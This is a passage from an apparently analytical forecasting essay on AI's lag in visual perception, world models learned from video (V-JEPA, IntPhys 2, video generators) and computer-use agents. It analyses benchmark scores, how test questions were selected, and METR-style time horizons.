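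The exaggeration depends on the model failing the same questions each time. If it instead had a 5% chance of failing each question, the ones it happened to fail would be no harder than the others, and it would score 95% on them the next time.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, used a strict filter of this kind. The organisers tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model could answer, which guaranteed low first scores (University of Sydney, 2026). Stanford HAI reports that leading models then gained 30 percentage points in a year. Part of that gain was probably a rebound from the low scores the filter had produced.

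Kelly and colleagues used a milder filter. They kept an original question if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and one of the five was a small, cheap model that still gets about a third of the final prompts wrong. The variants had to pass a similar test with seven models. The filter lowers those seven models' scores the most, so the table above leaves them out of the First Exam rows. Later models had no part in choosing the original questions, but they often have the same weaknesses. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, though they did well on the other three.

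Selecting questions that models fail also collects bad questions, because good models will "fail" a question whose official answer is wrong. After people had tried the First Exam questions, 251 families remained. An audit then removed 115 of them for faults such as ambiguity, wrong answers or variants that had changed the task. Without this audit, the measured gap would have been much larger, and faulty questions would have accounted for part of it.

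Humanity's Sixth Sense instead selected questions by whether people agreed on the answers. Guo and colleagues started with 3,466 questions and kept the 522 on which three rounds of reviewers agreed. They didn't test the questions against models in any of those rounds. This selection raises the human score because it removes questions on which people differ, but it can't account for most of the gap. Even if people had scored 80% on a less selective set and Astra's score had stayed the same, people would have led by 26 points.

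Some official answers on that test are debatable. One question shows a picture of a heap of rubble and asks what caused it. Astra answered that an earthquake had probably toppled the gravestones, but the official answer is that nobody can tell from the picture. A few questions like this would limit the scores of both models and people, but people scored 93.1%, so the limit is high.

### Seeing or reasoning

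The forecast depends partly on whether models fail because they misread the picture or because they reason badly about it. Reasoning has been improving very quickly, and progress in mathematics and code might carry over to reasoning about scenes. But better reasoning won't help much if models misread the picture.

Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 sort the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam by cause, and it attributed 73% of them to visual perception. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31%, and miscounting for 23%. Fable was one of the models tested, but a second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, attributed almost the same share (72%) to perception. Only 58% of the prompts contain a picture, so prompts with a picture produced at least about twice as many wrong answers each as prompts without one.

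Many of the mistakes were small. In 40% of the cases the judge examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, also often caused mistakes.

Letting the models reason for longer did little to reduce these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its strict score on mathematical and rule-following questions rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its score on vision questions rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Across 18 models, extra effort added an average of 28.5 points on questions about following strict instructions and 1.9 points on counting objects. Exceptions include GPT-6.2 Astra, whose vision score rose from 83.7% to 90.2%.

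Models show the same split with clocks. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reports that when models read the time correctly, they almost always got the follow-up questions right, such as adding hours or converting between time zones. Extra reasoning didn't help them read the clocks. On ClockBench's leaderboard, the ordinary version of one Qwen model scored 39.4% and its "thinking" version scored 14.4%.

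Humanity's Sixth Sense gives a less clear-cut answer. Guo and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 sort 8,573 failures into three groups. It attributed 53% to perception, 41% to missing or misreading something that the scene only implies, and 5% to faulty logic. The largest cause in the second group, at 21% of all failures, was missing the decisive cue. For example, one question shows a robot lying upside down and asks what would have to happen for it to move by itself. GPT-6 Sol answered that it needed power and a program to turn its wheels. That could be a failure to see that the robot was upside down or to realise that this mattered. If every missed cue counts as a perception failure, perception accounts for about three quarters of the failures, close to the share on Humanity's First Exam.

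The labels are somewhat uncertain because Opus had to guess the cause from the question, the official answer and the model's answer, without the picture. The low figure for faulty logic is probably the most reliable of the three, since logic is the part a reader can check from text alone.

#### The same puzzle in another form

Puzzles allow a more direct comparison, because a tester can change how a puzzle looks without changing the reasoning it needs. Raven's matrices, familiar from IQ tests, are grids of shapes with one piece missing. Vision-language models have scored 15 to 40 points higher on them when given the puzzle as text instead of an image. The text makes the puzzle easier because whoever wrote it has already picked out the features that matter, but picking out those features is the visual part of the task.

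In ARC-AGI puzzles, the solver must infer a rule from a few examples on a grid of coloured squares. Enlarging a puzzle makes it harder for models, even though the rule stays the same and a person would hardly notice the difference. This is weaker evidence about visual perception, because a larger grid also gives the model more squares to track and a longer answer to write.

The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games without instructions. Players have to discover the controls, rules and goal by trying things. ARC Prize, which runs the test, had about 500 members of the public play the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of the levels, and its best score was 99.9%.

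The same model that scored 53.6% on questions about everyday scenes can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game more efficiently than most people. In its notes, Astra turned each game into a compact code of its own, with colours as numbers, positions as coordinates and plans as lists of operations. This may explain its efficiency, because once a game is in that form, the rest is the kind of reasoning that language models do best.

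The games suit this method because a model can rewrite a grid of coloured squares as symbols and lose almost nothing. A photograph of a plough team has no such notation, so a model can write down that the chains are taut only if it has already seen that they are. ARC Prize similarly says the result is limited because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

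Overall, the evidence suggests that models' main weakness is in seeing. They recognise objects well, but seeing also includes judging size, distance, depth, direction and which details matter. It is hard to say whether that last skill is perception or reasoning.

### When a second look helps

Tools can partly make up for a model's poor sight by letting it crop or enlarge a picture or pull more frames from a clip. Guo and colleagues ran four models inside Claude Code and Codex, programs from Anthropic and OpenAI that let a model use tools over many steps. On a subset of 388 questions, Claude Code raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.8% to 51.3% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 41.2% to 57.7%. Codex brought smaller gains, but GPT-6 Astra in Codex had the highest score overall, 59.3%.

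Missed cues fell from 154 to 110, and misidentified people and objects from 181 to 147. If a model corrects an error by zooming in, it was able to perceive the detail but had looked in the wrong place or at too low a resolution.

The number of depth errors barely changed, from 102 to 101. In these errors, the model assumes that two things that overlap in the picture are also lined up in space. In one question, the model must say whether the "T" in a shop sign would land on a stop sign if it fell straight down. Astra answered that it would, because the two were aligned in the photograph. Enlarging a flat picture adds no information about depth, so the model has to infer depth from other cues, as people do with photographs.

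The workaround also takes much more computation and time. In Claude Code, the models used about 12 to 14 times as many thinking tokens as before, and typically took 57 to 72 steps per question. That could be acceptable for an office task if the answer mattered enough, but a robot deciding whether a box would fit through a door could not wait that long.

More tool use doesn't always make models more accurate. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests models on 161 questions about scientific images and gives them tools for running code and inspecting the images. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per question as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored 60% to Sol's 59%. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 64%, answering 103 of the questions correctly on all three attempts. These results are more relevant to automating research in fields such as biology, where some of the evidence is visual,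 than to automating AI research.

### One weakness behind several gaps

A model that misjudges where things are in relation to one another will misread the hands of a clock, follow the wrong arrow in a diagram, and misjudge whether a musician could reach the conductor. These failures show up on different benchmarks, but some of them may stem from the same problem. A forecaster who lists them separately may therefore overestimate how many research problems have to be solved before AI can do a given job.

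Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the strict score on vision questions in Humanity's First Exam rose from 30.5% to 62.4%, and on spatial questions from 33.4% to 74.3%. The score on language and general reasoning questions rose only from 81.5% to 83.3%. That category had less room to rise, but it still had 18 points to gain. The vision and spatial scores rose together, which suggests a shared cause. Whatever Anthropic changed seems to have helped with pictures and space in particular.

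Memory limits can make a score misleading in the same way. In one version of ARC-AGI-3, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while in another it also keeps its earlier reasoning. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% in the first and 98.6% in the second. The model mainly needed a better way to retain what it had worked out, but someone who saw only the lower score might have concluded that it was poor at exploring or planning.

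Visual gaps don't all have the same cause, however. Depth errors that persisted after repeated looking probably need a different fix from the missed cues that repeated looking corrected. Social questions may depend as much on knowing how people behave as on reading the picture more accurately. Models also differ in their weak spots. On 27 questions about what is within reach, Astra got 22% right at maximum effort while Claude Opus 5.5 got 59%, though Astra was better overall. The exact figures are unreliable with so few questions, but a gap this wide suggests that existing methods can already do much better on these questions than the leading model does.

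A forecast that treats each low score as an independent obstacle will tend to predict transformative AI too late, because one advance can remove several obstacles. Assuming that a single breakthrough in vision would remove them all is the opposite mistake.

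## Learning how the physical world behaves from video

If general-purpose models keep improving on everyday scenes as they did in 2026, forecasters can extend the trend to estimate roughly when the models will reach human-level sight. They can't do this for a gap that needs a new kind of method, because nobody knows when someone will find one. Some forecasters therefore sort missing abilities by the size of the advance each one needs, and others list learning from video as a separate unsolved problem.

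Learning from video here means learning how objects behave by watching them, for example that a cup still exists when a box hides it, or that a ball can't roll through a brick. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, thinks large language models are a dead end for this and that AI needs world models instead. He defines a world model as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action (Brown University, 2026). A robot with such a model can compare the likely results of several actions before it moves.

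### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun argues that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence, and he compares the data a child sees with the text a large language model trains on. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerve carries about one megabyte per second. That makes about 58 million megabytes, which he rounds up to 10<sup>14</sup> bytes. *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, from Economist Writing Every Day, quotes him as saying that a large language model trains on about as many bytes of text, which would take a person 400,000 years to read.

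These numbers are very rough. In an earlier version, which *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) sets out, the two optic nerves carried 20 megabytes per second and the child had seen 50 times as much data as the largest models. The later version gives the child no advantage in quantity, so the argument has to rest on what the data contain. Video is also very repetitive, since each frame is nearly the same as the one before. LeCun sees this as a strength, because a model can learn by predicting a hidden part of a video from the rest, which works only if the parts are related.

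The comparison is an argument only against systems that learn from text alone, and the leading models of late 2026 also take in images and video. People blind from birth become intelligent adults, so intelligence in general can't require this much visual data, though blind people do learn about solid objects by touch.

LeCun next considers what a model should predict. Suppose a camera films a ball rolling across a lawn. A model can predict the ball's path, but not the exact position of each blade of grass in the wind. If the ball covers 1% of the frame, a model that must predict every pixel gets nearly all of its training signal from the other 99%, and uses much of its capacity on detail that nobody could predict.

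LeCun's solution is to have the model predict abstract representations of the video instead of its pixels. An encoder turns the video into these representations, which are lists of numbers. Because the encoder learns at the same time as the model, it can keep the ball's path and drop the grass. LeCun calls this design a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

### How V-JEPA 2 works

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, applied the idea to more than a million hours of internet video. They worked mostly at Meta, and LeCun was one of them. Their software cuts each clip into small blocks, two frames deep and 16 pixels square, and hides some of them. The encoder, which has about a billion parameters, turns the visible blocks into representations. A smaller network, the predictor, receives these along with the positions of the hidden blocks, and predicts representations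 for the blocks it can't see. Training minimises

$$\lVert P(\Delta, E(x)) - \bar{E}(y) \rVert_1 ,$$

where *x* is the clip with blocks hidden, *y* is the full clip, Δ marks the hidden positions, *E* is the encoder and *P* is the predictor. The target comes from $\bar{E}$, a copy of the encoder that averages its recent versions and changes slowly. This guards against a trivial solution in which the encoder gives every clip the same representation and the predictor is therefore always right.

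At this point the model can fill in missing video but can't predict the effects of actions. Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with a record of its movements. Nobody labelled the tasks or marked which attempts had succeeded. The new predictor takes the current frame and a movement and outputs a representation of the next frame.

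To plan, the system needs a photograph of the desired result. It samples 800 possible actions, predicts where each would lead, and measures how far each prediction is from the representation of the photograph. It then samples again around the best candidates. After ten rounds, the arm carries out the best action, and the system repeats the process from the new scene.

Assran and colleagues tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. The table gives success rates from the second laboratory, with ten trials per task. Octo is a robot model that learned by imitating demonstrations, and Cosmos is a video generator that the researchers adapted for planning.

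| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a position | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 50% | 10% | 0% |

The comparison with Cosmos favours abstract prediction, and speed is a large part of the difference. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose an action, while Cosmos took four minutes even though it evaluated only a tenth as many candidates. A pick-and-place attempt lasts 18 steps, so V-JEPA 2 needed about five minutes of planning and Cosmos over an hour. But ten trials is a small number, the team that built V-JEPA 2 also set up the models it was compared with, and as far as the team knew, nobody had used Cosmos to control a robot before. Cosmos also falls between pixel prediction and abstract prediction, because it predicts in a compressed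 space designed so that the picture can be rebuilt from it.

The robot also needed a good deal of help from the researchers, who tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked. For pick-and-place tasks, they supplied photographs of two intermediate stages as well as the final one. Errors accumulate when the model predicts many steps ahead, so it can't yet plan a long task from a single picture of the result.

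#### Later versions

In *V-JEPA 2.1*, Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) found that V-JEPA 2 represented fine spatial detail poorly. They traced this to the training objective, which scored predictions only for the hidden blocks and so did little to train the encoder to record detail in the visible ones. Scoring every block improved the detail but lowered accuracy at recognising actions from 72.8% to 62.5%. Applying the same objective at several layers of the encoder restored nearly all of the lost accuracy.

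The finished model, which also had more parameters and far more training images, cut the error in estimating depth by about half and raised the robot's success rate at grasping by 20%. Repeated looking didn't fix depth errors in general-purpose models, so this improvement may help them. The gains in prediction were much smaller. On a test of predicting which kitchen action will come one second later, V-JEPA 2 included the right action among its five best guesses 39.7% of the time and the new version 40.8%.

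### Possible and impossible events

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tests intuitive physics more directly. The benchmark has 1,416 computer-generated clips of about ten seconds each, in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path and either goes straight or suddenly changes course. Going straight is impossible if a brick is in the way, and changing course is impossible if there is no brick to hit. A model therefore can't tell which clips are impossible from the motion alone.

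People saw ten ordinary clips for practice and then rated others for plausibility. Bordes and colleagues asked general-purpose models whether each clip was plausible. For models that predict video, the researchers used prediction error as a measure of surprise, on the theory that an impossible event should be harder to predict. This method borrows from research on infants, who look longer at events that seem to break physical laws. The table compares the results with those on the original IntPhys, which had much simpler scenes. Random guessing would score 50%.

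| Model | What it predicts | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Learned representations | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Learned representations | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos | Compressed images | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | | | 96.4% |

A review in *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (2026) says that intuitive physics emerges in video JEPAs while pixel generators and language models stay near chance. That fairly describes results on the older test, but all of these models do badly on IntPhys 2. Even those scores are slightly inflated, because Bordes and colleagues reported the best of about a dozen runs for most models. By then, V-JEPA 2 had trained on more than 60 times as many hours of video as the four-year-old in LeCun's comparison has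 been awake. Too little video therefore can't be the only reason it did badly, although its clips were short and low-resolution and, unlike a child, it couldn't touch anything.

*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, November 2026) applied linear probes to IntPhys 2. A probe using V-JEPA 2's representations could tell possible from impossible events 57.9% of the time, compared with 49.2% for one using the representations of a model trained to fill in pixels. V-JEPA 2's more abstract representations do seem to contain a little more information about physics, but the study measured the same 2025 model in another way, so it doesn't show whether models have improved since then. Neither study tested GPT-6, Gemini 4 or their contemporaries.

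Hristov and colleagues also questioned whether prediction error is a good measure of surprise. They rendered videos of a ball that falls towards either a solid platform or a gap, and then either stops or keeps falling. V-JEPA 2's error was higher on average when the ball stopped, both over the gap, where stopping is impossible, and on the platform, where the ball should stop. The error depended on how the ball moved, not on whether the motion was physically possible. This casts some doubt on the IntPhys 2 scores for predictive models, which use the same measure.

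For planning, it matters more that predictions respond properly to actions. Hristov and colleagues tested three models that take actions as input, including *LeWorldModel* (2026), a JEPA that learns directly from pixels. The error rose in all three when they supplied the wrong action, as it should, but it also rose when they changed only the colours.

The nearest 2026 evidence on general-purpose models comes from other tests. *PhysMind* (2026) reports results on pairs of clips in which the objects start in the same places but differ in a hidden property such as weight, so the outcomes differ. GPT-5.5 got both clips right for about 22% of the pairs, roughly what guessing would give. The paper's own system works around the problem by turning the video into a simulation and running it, but it reached only 27%. *PhyGround* (2026) gives examples of Gemini 3.1 Pro misjudging generated clips. Gemini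 gave the lowest possible mark to a collision between two steel balls that people found realistic, and full marks to a fall that people said broke the law of gravity. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how often Gemini makes such mistakes.

### Video generators as reasoners

Video generators take the opposite approach to LeCun's and produce every pixel of the result. If they could do this accurately enough for unfamiliar situations, they would be world models of a kind, even if they wasted some capacity on irrelevant details such as grass.

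*A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026), or VBVR, tests this by giving a generator an opening picture and an instruction, such as to move a dot through a maze, collect a key and take it to the door of the same colour. A program then scores the video. In the key task, collecting the key earns 35% of the score and reaching the right door earns 25%, so a partial solution gets some credit. People scored 0.974, OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 0.546 and Google's Veo 3.1 scored 0.480.

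The project also produced about a million training clips. Fine-tuning an open-weight generator, Wan2.2, on half of them raised its overall score from 0.371 to 0.685, well above Sora 2's. The next table shows how the score changed with the amount of training.

| Training clips | Familiar task types | New task types |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.412 | 0.329 |
| 100,000 | 0.701 | 0.545 |
| 200,000 | 0.767 | 0.611 |
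| 300,000 | 0.763 | 0.601 |
| 400,000 | 0.771 | 0.593 |
| 500,000 | 0.760 | 0.610 |
| People | 0.960 | 0.988 |

Training on 100 kinds of task clearly helped the model with kinds it had never seen. But nearly all the gain came from the first 200,000 clips, after which both scores moved up and down only a little. The Decoder's *Video AI models hit a reasoning ceiling* reports that the researchers consider this a fundamental bottleneck in current video generators that more data won't fix.

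The plateau supports a narrower conclusion, that adding more clips of this kind stops helping when the model is trained this way. The extra clips came from the same task generators, so they added mazes but no new kinds of problem. The researchers made one pass through the data and used LoRA, a low-compute fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. A larger model, full retraining or a thousand kinds of task might do better, but the researchers tried none of these.

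A second generator, LTX-2.3, also levelled off, at a lower score. The plateau is therefore less likely to be a quirk of Wan2.2, but both models had the same data and the same kind of fine-tuning, so either of those could be the cause instead of the architecture. Showing that the architecture is the cause would require training a different one on the same clips and getting a better result. The test as it stands can't evaluate V-JEPA 2 because that model doesn't produce video.

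Drawing errors also cause some of the failures. In longer sequences the dot sometimes flickers or splits in two, which ruins the answer even if the model had found the right route. The researchers used simple scenes to limit this problem, but they accept that they can't fully separate drawing errors from reasoning errors.

*How Far Are Video Models from True Multimodal Reasoning?* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found larger gaps using CLVG-Bench, a set of more than 1,000 prompts that combine text, pictures, sound and video. The best generators, such as Seedance 2.0, succeeded less than 25% of the time on tasks that require logic, and almost never when they had to respond to a user over several turns. They produced more plausible physics when first given a vision-language model's explanation of the situation, so vision-language models already have part of what the generators lack.

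### Progress without a new architecture

Veo 3 is the best evidence from video generation against LeCun. In a September 2025 study involving Google DeepMind, it solved mazes, spotted symmetries and simulated physical relationships without training for any of those tasks. The Decoder reports that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and others think video models could become the basis for world models. Veo later scored 0.480 on VBVR, which shows how unreliable such abilities still were. But they did appear in a system built to make realistic video, and LeCun's argument about wasted capacity gives little reason to expect that.

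General-purpose models have also improved on the everyday scenes in Humanity's Sixth Sense. These gains are hard to reconcile with LeCun's remark, quoted by Fortune (2026), that language systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". However, the changes behind the gains are unpublished and could include new ways of training the encoder.

The two approaches may be complementary. When Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model, the combination set records among models of its size on several tests of video understanding. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) added the same encoder's representations to a robot model built on a vision-language model. Success rates rose by about 7% on two sets of tasks, and on a real robot the combined system beat the original with a fifth of the training examples. If abstract prediction proves to be what current models lack, laboratories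 could add it to their existing models without starting again.

### LeCun's company and the date

LeCun told Meta in November 2025 that he was leaving (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). His new company, AMI Labs, launched in March 2026 to build world models and has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). The same article says that preprints from his circle in May support the theory behind JEPA but show that current models are still brittle. In July he still called language models "completely useless, essentially" for real signals such as industrial video (French Tech Journal, *LeCun at RAISE*). In October he was equally dismissive of warnings that AI could wipe out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

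AMI Labs has given outsiders little to judge it by. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a September TechCrunch article, singles out the company for its secrecy. The public evidence for LeCun's approach therefore still comes mainly from the V-JEPA models and the work built on them. This is good evidence that abstract prediction is efficient for controlling robots, but not that it gives a model a child's understanding of physics.

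Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that present methods are enough, in which case the gap has an 80% chance of closing by 2030 and is almost certain to close by 2040. If closing it takes a new method, suppose those chances are 20% and 60%. The overall chance that the gap closes is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% by 2030 and about 84% by 2040. These inputs are only illustrative, but they show that doubt about the method mostly adds a long tail of late dates. That tail matters most for physical work, and it would shrink if automated AI research came first.

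## Operating a computer by looking at the screen

Nobody can yet check whether learning from video needs a new method, but how well AI operates a computer by sight is easier to judge. In 2025, researchers measured how far AI lagged at this task and made forecasts that can be checked against 2026 scores.

A computer-use agent is a model that operates a computer through its screen. Software sends the model a screenshot, and the model replies with an action, such as a click at specific coordinates or a series of keystrokes. The software then carries out the action and sends a new screenshot. An hour's work can take hundreds of these rounds. The agent has to read small text and find the right button, and it sees nothing between screenshots.

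### METR's comparison of domains

METR had measured time horizons mainly on software and research tasks. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the method to nine existing benchmarks. METR took published scores, ran almost no new experiments, and used whatever data was available to estimate how long each task would take a person. The table shows how it made these estimates for eight of the benchmarks.

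| Benchmark | Tasks | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Short jobs on a real desktop | Length of human demonstrations |
| WebArena | Jobs on copies of everyday websites | Recordings of people doing them |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes to real software | Annotators' estimates for an engineer who knows the code |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming puzzles | A METR researcher's own practice times |
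| MATH | Contest mathematics | The same researcher timed himself on 28 problems |
| Mock AIME | Harder contest mathematics | A three-hour exam shared out over 15 questions |
| GPQA Diamond | Expert science questions | Average of two experts' times |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Length of the video |

On OSWorld, people succeed 72.36% of the time, so METR divided each human time by 0.7236 to account for failed attempts. The research group Epoch AI gives the median human time as about 112 seconds, or about 155 seconds after this correction.

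METR then fitted a logistic model. If *p* is an agent's chance of completing a task, *t* the time the task takes a person and *h* the agent's time horizon, then

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{\beta \log_2(h/t)}.$$

When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the odds of success are even (*p* = 50%). Each doubling of the task's length divides the odds by $e^{\beta}$. On METR's own software tasks, β averages about 0.6, so each doubling divides the odds by about 1.8. A task eight times as long as the horizon is three doublings beyond it, so the odds of success are $e^{-3 \times 0.6} \approx 0.165$, a 14% chance.

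For many benchmarks, METR had only the published overall score, which isn't enough to work out both *h* and β. In those cases it assumed β was 0.6 and searched for the horizon that would produce that score. These estimates are noisy, and METR warns that they can be far off when the horizon is much longer or shorter than the typical task.

Time horizons on software, mathematics and science questions were roughly 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. On OSWorld and WebArena they were 40 to 100 times shorter, or about two minutes, but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's driver-assistance system was improving much more slowly.

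One possible reason for the short horizons was clumsy use of the mouse. The OSWorld paper reports inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of the 550 failures examined. The agents often planned the right steps and then clicked in the wrong place. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) gives poor perception as an example of what caused the gap.

Results on WebArena suggest that perception wasn't the only cause. Agents there could read a page's underlying structure as text, so they didn't have to find buttons in a picture, yet their horizons were also about 50 times shorter than in other domains.

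### Converting the gap into months

If the horizons for computer use and software grow at the same rate, a fixed ratio between them means a fixed lag in time. A 50-fold gap is $\log_2 50 \approx 5.64$ doublings, so computer use would be about 23 months behind software if horizons double every four months, and just over 39 months behind if they double every seven. Across METR's full range of 40 to 100 times, the lag is 21 to 27 months at the faster rate and 37 to 47 months at the slower one.

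The seven-month rate comes from the trend since 2019. METR (2026) checked it against a revised set of tasks in January and again got 196 days, which it rounds to seven months. At exactly 196 days, the lag for a 50-fold gap is about 36 months.

METR's software horizon was about 100 minutes in early 2025. On these figures, computer use would reach the same level in early 2027 if its horizon doubled every four months, and in mid-2028 if it doubled every seven. Both dates assume steady growth. METR had data on hardly any domains with short horizons, so it couldn't tell whether such domains tend to catch up or stall.

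METR points out that the date when AI automates research or the wider economy will probably depend on progress in the last skills to be automated. An average across domains can therefore rise quickly without bringing that date much closer.

### Why video has no horizon

METR tried to include video understanding but could not assign it a time horizon, because a video's length barely predicts how hard the questions about it are. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that slow decline continued, it would still score above 50% on a 1,000-minute video.

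Taken literally, that is a horizon of more than 16 hours, far beyond the software horizon at the time. But the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro usually lost track of the cups and other hidden items in ten-second clips. A horizon based on video length would hide this weakness.

One possible explanation is that long videos contain a lot of irrelevant footage. METR tested this with CG-Bench, whose annotators marked the footage needed to answer each question. When METR ran GPT-4o-mini on all 3,000 questions, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point each time the length of the relevant footage doubled, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

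METR suspects that the number of steps needed to answer a question doesn't grow with the video's length. An hour of software work contains many steps that can each go wrong, whereas a question about an hour of film may depend on two or three moments. A person with a video player can also skip to those moments, so the running time doesn't measure human effort. METR reported a horizon only if β was at least 0.25 for most models, and video didn't meet that requirement.

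Forecasters therefore lack a convenient measure of one of the abilities they most want to track. They have to use percentage scores on particular tests, and those scores depend heavily on how the testers chose the questions.

### Patel's argument that progress would be slow

A month before METR's comparison, Dwarkesh Patel argued in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that computer use would be hard to fix. Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, had told him to expect reliable agents by the end of 2026. They imagined telling an AI to do your taxes. It would search your email and shopping orders, write to people for missing invoices, ask about doubtful expenses and submit the form.

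Patel gave several reasons to doubt this. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, so if a task takes two hours, the agent must work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. Working from screenshots also takes more computation than working from text.

He also thought there was too little data. Language models learned from decades of text that people had put on the internet for other reasons, but no comparable record exists of people using computers, with each screen matched to the action that followed. He considered whether models could write millions of practice programs for themselves, but he argued that even simple ideas take a long time to get working. About two years passed between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, although the idea of training on problems with checkable answers seems simple in hindsight.

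Patel gave a 50% chance that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, as well as a competent manager could in a week. He compared computer use in 2025 to language models at the time of GPT-2, four years before GPT-4. He expected impressive demonstrations in 2026 and 2027, so a demonstration alone would not contradict his forecast.

### What happened to the scores

When Patel was writing, the best agents scored a little over 40% on OSWorld. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a later version of the test. In August, an agent from a company in Zhejiang, China, took first place on the leaderboard with 90.2% (赵, 2026, *中国智能体登顶OSWorld 90.2%成功率拿下双项冠军*). Both 2026 scores are higher than the 72.36% people scored in the original study.

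Progress was still slower than some expected. Epoch AI's forecast of more than 85% by the end of 2025 was probably at least half a year too early.

METR's formula can roughly convert these scores into time horizons. The calculation below assumes β is 0.6 and every task takes the median human time. It also includes *OSWorld 2.0*, a harder test with a median task length of 1.6 hours.

| Date | Agent and test | Score | Implied horizon |
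|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | UI-TARS-1.5, OSWorld | 42.5% | 1.8 minutes |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, OSWorld-Verified | 83.5% | 17 minutes |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, *OSWorld 2.0* | 20.6% | 20 minutes |
| August 2026 | Zhejiang agent, OSWorld | 90.2% | 34 minutes |

The two estimates for Opus 4.8 are surprisingly close, given that one comes from two-minute tasks and the other from tasks 48 times as long. A horizon of two minutes in March 2025 would have grown to about 9 minutes by June 2026 if it doubled every seven months, and to about 27 minutes if it doubled every four. Both estimates fall within that range.

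So computer-use horizons seem to have kept growing exponentially, as METR's conversion assumed, but they don't seem to have caught up with software horizons. Those have grown to about a working week, around 70 times the 34 minutes in the last row. The comparison is crude because the newest models have no comparable estimate for computer use, but it suggests that the gap was about as wide in mid-2026 as in 2025.

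#### Longer jobs

XLANG Lab and its collaborators built *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) because they thought short tasks gave a misleading impression of progress. A score of 83.5% makes computer use look nearly solved. The new benchmark has 108 tasks, which use real desktop programs and copies of services such as email, banking and team chat.

In one task, which resembles Patel's tax example, the agent has to file an expense claim. It must read the company's rules, find the receipts in an email account and match them to bank charges. It must also look up the employee's details in an old report, react to an email that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting the claim through an old-fashioned website.

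Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% of the available partial credit. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, and a task counts as completed only if every part of the goal is met. Each attempt cost about $72, or about $45 for each hour a person would have needed. Because about four in five attempts did not complete the task, the cost per completed task was about $350.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on the same test in September 2026, at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores probably include partial credit, because otherwise GPT-5.6 Sol would have finished five times as many tasks as GPT-5.5, which finished 13.0%. If they do, the best partial-credit score rose by about 18 points in three months, and the share of tasks that Astra finishes is unknown.

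The results also show the limits of the horizon calculation. Claude Opus 4.7's 18.2% implies a horizon of about 17 minutes, and an agent with that horizon should complete nearly 40% of half-hour tasks. But Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 completed only 20% to 24% of tasks shorter than 45 minutes, and none longer than 163 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, 44.4% were hard for the agents and only 11.1% were easy. XLANG Lab concludes that horizon trends from software carry over only partially, because some short tasks need quick reactions or careful looking.

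#### Judging the forecasts

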